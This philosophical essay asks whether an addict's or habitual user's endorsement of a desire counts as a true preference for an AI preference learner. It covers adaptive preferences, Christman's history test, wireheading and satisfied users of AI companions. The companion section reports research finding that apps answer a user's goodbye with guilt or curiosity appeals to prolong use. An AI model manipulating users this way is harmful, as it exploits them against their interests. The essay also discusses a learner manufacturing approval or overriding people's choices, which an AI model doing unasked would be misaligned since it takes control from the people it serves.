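Pickard points out that drugs can numb grief or fill an empty day, and in "Addiction and the Self" (2021) she argues that they can also provide an identity. Someone who has been an addict for most of their adult life may have friends, routines and a sense of self that are all tied to using. Recovery threatens to leave them without an identity. Continuing to use makes sense for them even when the pleasure has gone, because they see themselves as an addict and using is part of being one.

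*What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) takes its title from experiments in which isolated animals had little to do but take the drug. When researchers later offered rats a choice, most preferred sweetened water to cocaine. People differ from rats, but these experiments raise the question of whether a willing addict approves of his craving because heroin really is the best thing he has ever found or because nobody has offered him anything better.

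### When the drug or hardship has produced the approval

Jon Elster discusses such approval in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes to fit what a person can get, without their noticing or intending it. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which someone who can't have a thing sets out to be content without it. Such a person tends to find more to value in what they can have, rather than disparaging what they can't have, as the fox does.

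A person who has lost their home and family may say that they never wanted that sort of life and that heroin suits them better. On Elster's view, a learner shouldn't take this at face value. To tell adaptation from learning, he suggests looking at what happens when the person gets more options. A preference learned from experience should survive, while an adaptive one may reverse. If the person gladly gives up heroin after moving into a flat and finding work, their earlier approval was probably sour grapes. The test is hard to apply in practice because someone must first provide the new options, such as the flat.

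John Christman asks instead what the person thinks of how the desire arose. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he gives a test with roughly these conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection, such as hypnosis or certain drugs, explains the lack of resistance.
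- Their reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman puts less weight on resistance and asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they learned its history. An alienated person feels constrained by the desire and wants to reject it, in addition to judging it bad.

The contented smoker started at fifteen because an older cousin smoked. Nicotine then changed their brain, and over the years they came to think of themselves as a smoker. When they reflect on this history, they might be disgusted and stop being contented, or they might be untroubled and say that they came to like coffee in much the same way. If they are untroubled and their reflection is sound, they pass Christman's test, and their desire to smoke is as much their own as any other.

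The problem with any stricter test is that almost everything people care about has causes outside reflection. Most people who love their home town would have loved another if they had been born there. Most believers share their parents' religion. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a Presbyterian and one as a Catholic. Each knows that they would have held the other's faith if the adoption agency had placed them with the other family. If an unchosen cause were enough to disqualify an endorsement, the twins would have no true religious preferences, and a learner could disregard either twin's burial wishes.

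The contented smoker and the person who loves their home town seem to differ in degree in how their attachments are caused. A childhood in a town gives a person reasons to love it, such as friends there and a knowledge of its streets, while nicotine acts directly on the brain. But the smoker also has reasons, including the pleasure of a cigarette after dinner and the conversations on the balcony. Love of a home town also comes partly from familiarity, since people grow fond of almost anything familiar. A line based on how the attachment is caused would put many smokers and townspeople on the same side.

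A person's approval of a habit may be truly their own even if it would not survive without its cause, because the practice that produces a commitment often sustains it as well. A believer who spent six months away from their congregation might lose their faith, but few people would conclude that they had never truly held it. A smoker who went six months without nicotine and then no longer approved of smoking would still have learned something useful.

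McConnell mentions a reply specific to drugs. Some drugs cause abnormal surges of dopamine, which may create desires out of proportion to anything the person gets from the drug and lead them to overrate it. If so, the drug has distorted the judgement the person uses to approve of it. This is a better objection than pointing out that the approval has a cause, because it identifies what has gone wrong. But to claim that an addict overrates being high, an observer needs some idea of how good being high really is, and the addict may disagree. Without that idea, a brain scan shows only that the desire is strong.

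Christman's test is fair to the twins because it lets people accept their own histories, and the willing addict passes it for the same reason. Any test that excluded him would have to reject some histories that people accept, and choosing which ones to reject would require a view of what is worth wanting.

### Machine-made bliss

Wireheading presents the same problem in an extreme form. In his essay on idealization, Carlsmith considers a person who would rate machine-made bliss above everything else after trying it. Before trying it, they want nothing to do with it. They care about their friends and work, and would not give them up for pleasure produced by electrodes.

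A hedonist who gives a person's present wishes no weight of their own has a case for connecting them to the machine whether they agree or not. The endorsement standard rules this out if it counts the endorsements people actually have. They want friendship and achievement, they approve of wanting them, and the machine would provide neither. Their gratitude afterwards would not excuse connecting them, just as it would not excuse someone who secretly gave them heroin.

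Idealized endorsement is a less reliable protection for someone who rejects wireheading. Nobody could have the full imaginative acquaintance that Lewis requires without coming very close to feeling the machine's bliss. If trying the machine counts as gaining information, the person who has tried it is better placed to judge, and they favour it. If trying it counts as damage to their judgement, the person who has not tried it should decide. Knowing how the machine affects the brain doesn't settle which description is right. A designer who wants the standard to protect people who reject wireheading therefore has to require their present consent or exclude this kind of acquaintance from the ideal conditions.

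Once someone has tried the machine and approves of it, the standard that counted against using it now supports it. Suppose a woman reads everything she can about the machine, thinks for a year, connects herself for a week, takes a month off and then decides to spend the rest of her life connected. She wants the bliss, wants to be moved by that desire, and has no regrets, so nothing in her attitudes counts against her choice. A learner could still refuse to help her, but her true preference couldn't justify the refusal.

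It should first make sure that she has found bliss. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a patient, known as B-19, who could press a button to stimulate his brain through electrodes. In three-hour sessions the patient pressed it up to 1,500 times, and he protested when the researchers took it away. Heath thought the stimulation produced intense pleasure. Berridge has questioned this, since each press may mainly have made the patient want to press again. The experiment was also part of an attempt to change the man's sexual orientation, which makes it a poor model of free choice.

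People who reject the machine may partly be rejecting change. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could leave it for reality. When he told them nothing about what their real life would be like, nearly half wanted to stay. Far fewer should have wanted to stay if people refuse such machines only because they prefer reality. People may endorse whichever life they already have, which would help explain both the person who refuses to be connected and the woman who refuses to be disconnected. This doesn't make either endorsement false, but it means that a learner can obtain a particular endorsement by choosing which life people start with.

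### Satisfied users of AI companions

AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, raise the question in a milder and much more common form. Someone might talk to one every evening for two years, know that it is software, and say that it makes their life better. Even if their friends find this sad, the endorsement standard implies that a learner should help the person continue, as it would help someone who spent every evening with a model railway.

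In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, removed erotic role play from the app, and many users wrote that they felt they had lost a partner. Many of them also defended the relationship when they were calm, which is better evidence that they endorsed it than their distress alone.

Some people call attachment to an AI companion an addiction. A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof that heavy use of AI companions is a distinct addiction. This is a reason not to treat satisfied users as patients, though the field is new and some users may still be harmed. The endorsement standard depends on whether users approve of the habit, so the diagnosis matters less than it seems to. Users who hate the habit have a claim to help in stopping even if no manual lists it as a disorder, and listing it would not change the minds of those who approve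 of it.

The history of the attachment is a more serious worry. In "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye with an appeal to guilt or curiosity, and that these messages kept people talking. Christman's test is useful here. A company could tell users how often the app had sent them such messages and how much longer they had stayed as a result, and then ask whether they still approved of the time they spent with it. Some would feel cheated. Others would say that their human friends do the same thing, and the test would give no further grounds for doubting their approval.

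### Three responses and their costs

A defender of the endorsement standard can accept what it implies about willing addicts, restrict it to endorsements with an acceptable history, or supplement it with a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes. The table gives the likely results for people who approve of their own desires.

| | Accept the result | Add Christman's test of history | Add an independent standard |
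|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker who knows the facts | Keep supplying cigarettes | The same, if they accept how they came to smoke | Depends on how health is weighed against pleasure |
| Person raised in a religion | Support their practice | The same, if they accept their upbringing | Depends on whether faith or community counts as good |
| Homeless heroin user who says the life suits them | Help them live it more safely | Doubtful if they would resent what hardship did to them | Offer housing and treatment, whatever they say |
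| Woman who chose the bliss machine | Leave her connected | The same, if trying it did not impair her judgement | Leave her if only pleasure counts, otherwise try to bring her back |

The simplest response is to accept that an endorsed addiction or habit is a true preference, and for most habits this is probably right. Adults may choose to live shorter lives for the sake of something they enjoy. But a learning system or a company would then have a reason to manufacture approval, since it could meet the standard by making people content with whatever it supplies. The standard would not rule out a population of happy addicts, provided that each of them agreed to the first dose or was too young to refuse it.

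A test of how a desire arose handles the crudest of these cases, such as a desire that someone implanted by deception and that the victim repudiates on finding out. The test is hard to apply, because the learner must know the desire's history and how the person would react to hearing it. It can also be unfair. Hardship has shaped the preferences of poor people more than those of rich people, so a learner that discounts whatever hardship produced will give less weight to the preferences of people whom others already ignore. It would discount the preferences of the heroin user who had lost their home, but not those of a wealthy drinker with the same craving and a comfortable childhood.

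Serene Khader tries to avoid this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that people with adaptive preferences need not lack autonomy. On her account, such preferences are incompatible with basic flourishing, bad conditions helped to form them, and the person might well change them under better conditions. She recommends working with people to change their circumstances rather than overruling them. Her proposal suits the case of the heroin user, where a learner could offer a flat without making it conditional on quitting. But the proposal relies on the idea of flourishing, so it already uses an independent standard.

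Of the three standards, only an independent one lets us judge that a life connected to a machine is bad even though the woman living it has no complaint. But someone has to choose that standard. A hedonist would leave her connected, and might want to connect everyone else. A person who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves would want to disconnect her. Anyone who wants to disconnect her needs an argument that doesn't depend on her agreement. Whoever chooses the standard may also make the error that Newman and colleagues found, of seeing one's own values as other people's true selves.

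Once someone has chosen an independent standard, the learner could use it to override people or only to decide what to promote. A learner that overrode people could cancel the contented smoker's order, stop the cellist's practice to protect her wrists, and end a satisfied user's evenings with a companion. Under the more limited use, a shopping assistant could fill the smoker's orders without ever suggesting a larger packet, and a company could decline to advertise bliss machines to people who had never asked about them. The willing addict would still get his drug, but the learner would not be allowed to turn other people into willing addicts. If it ever refused him the drug, it would have to say that it was overruling what he wanted.
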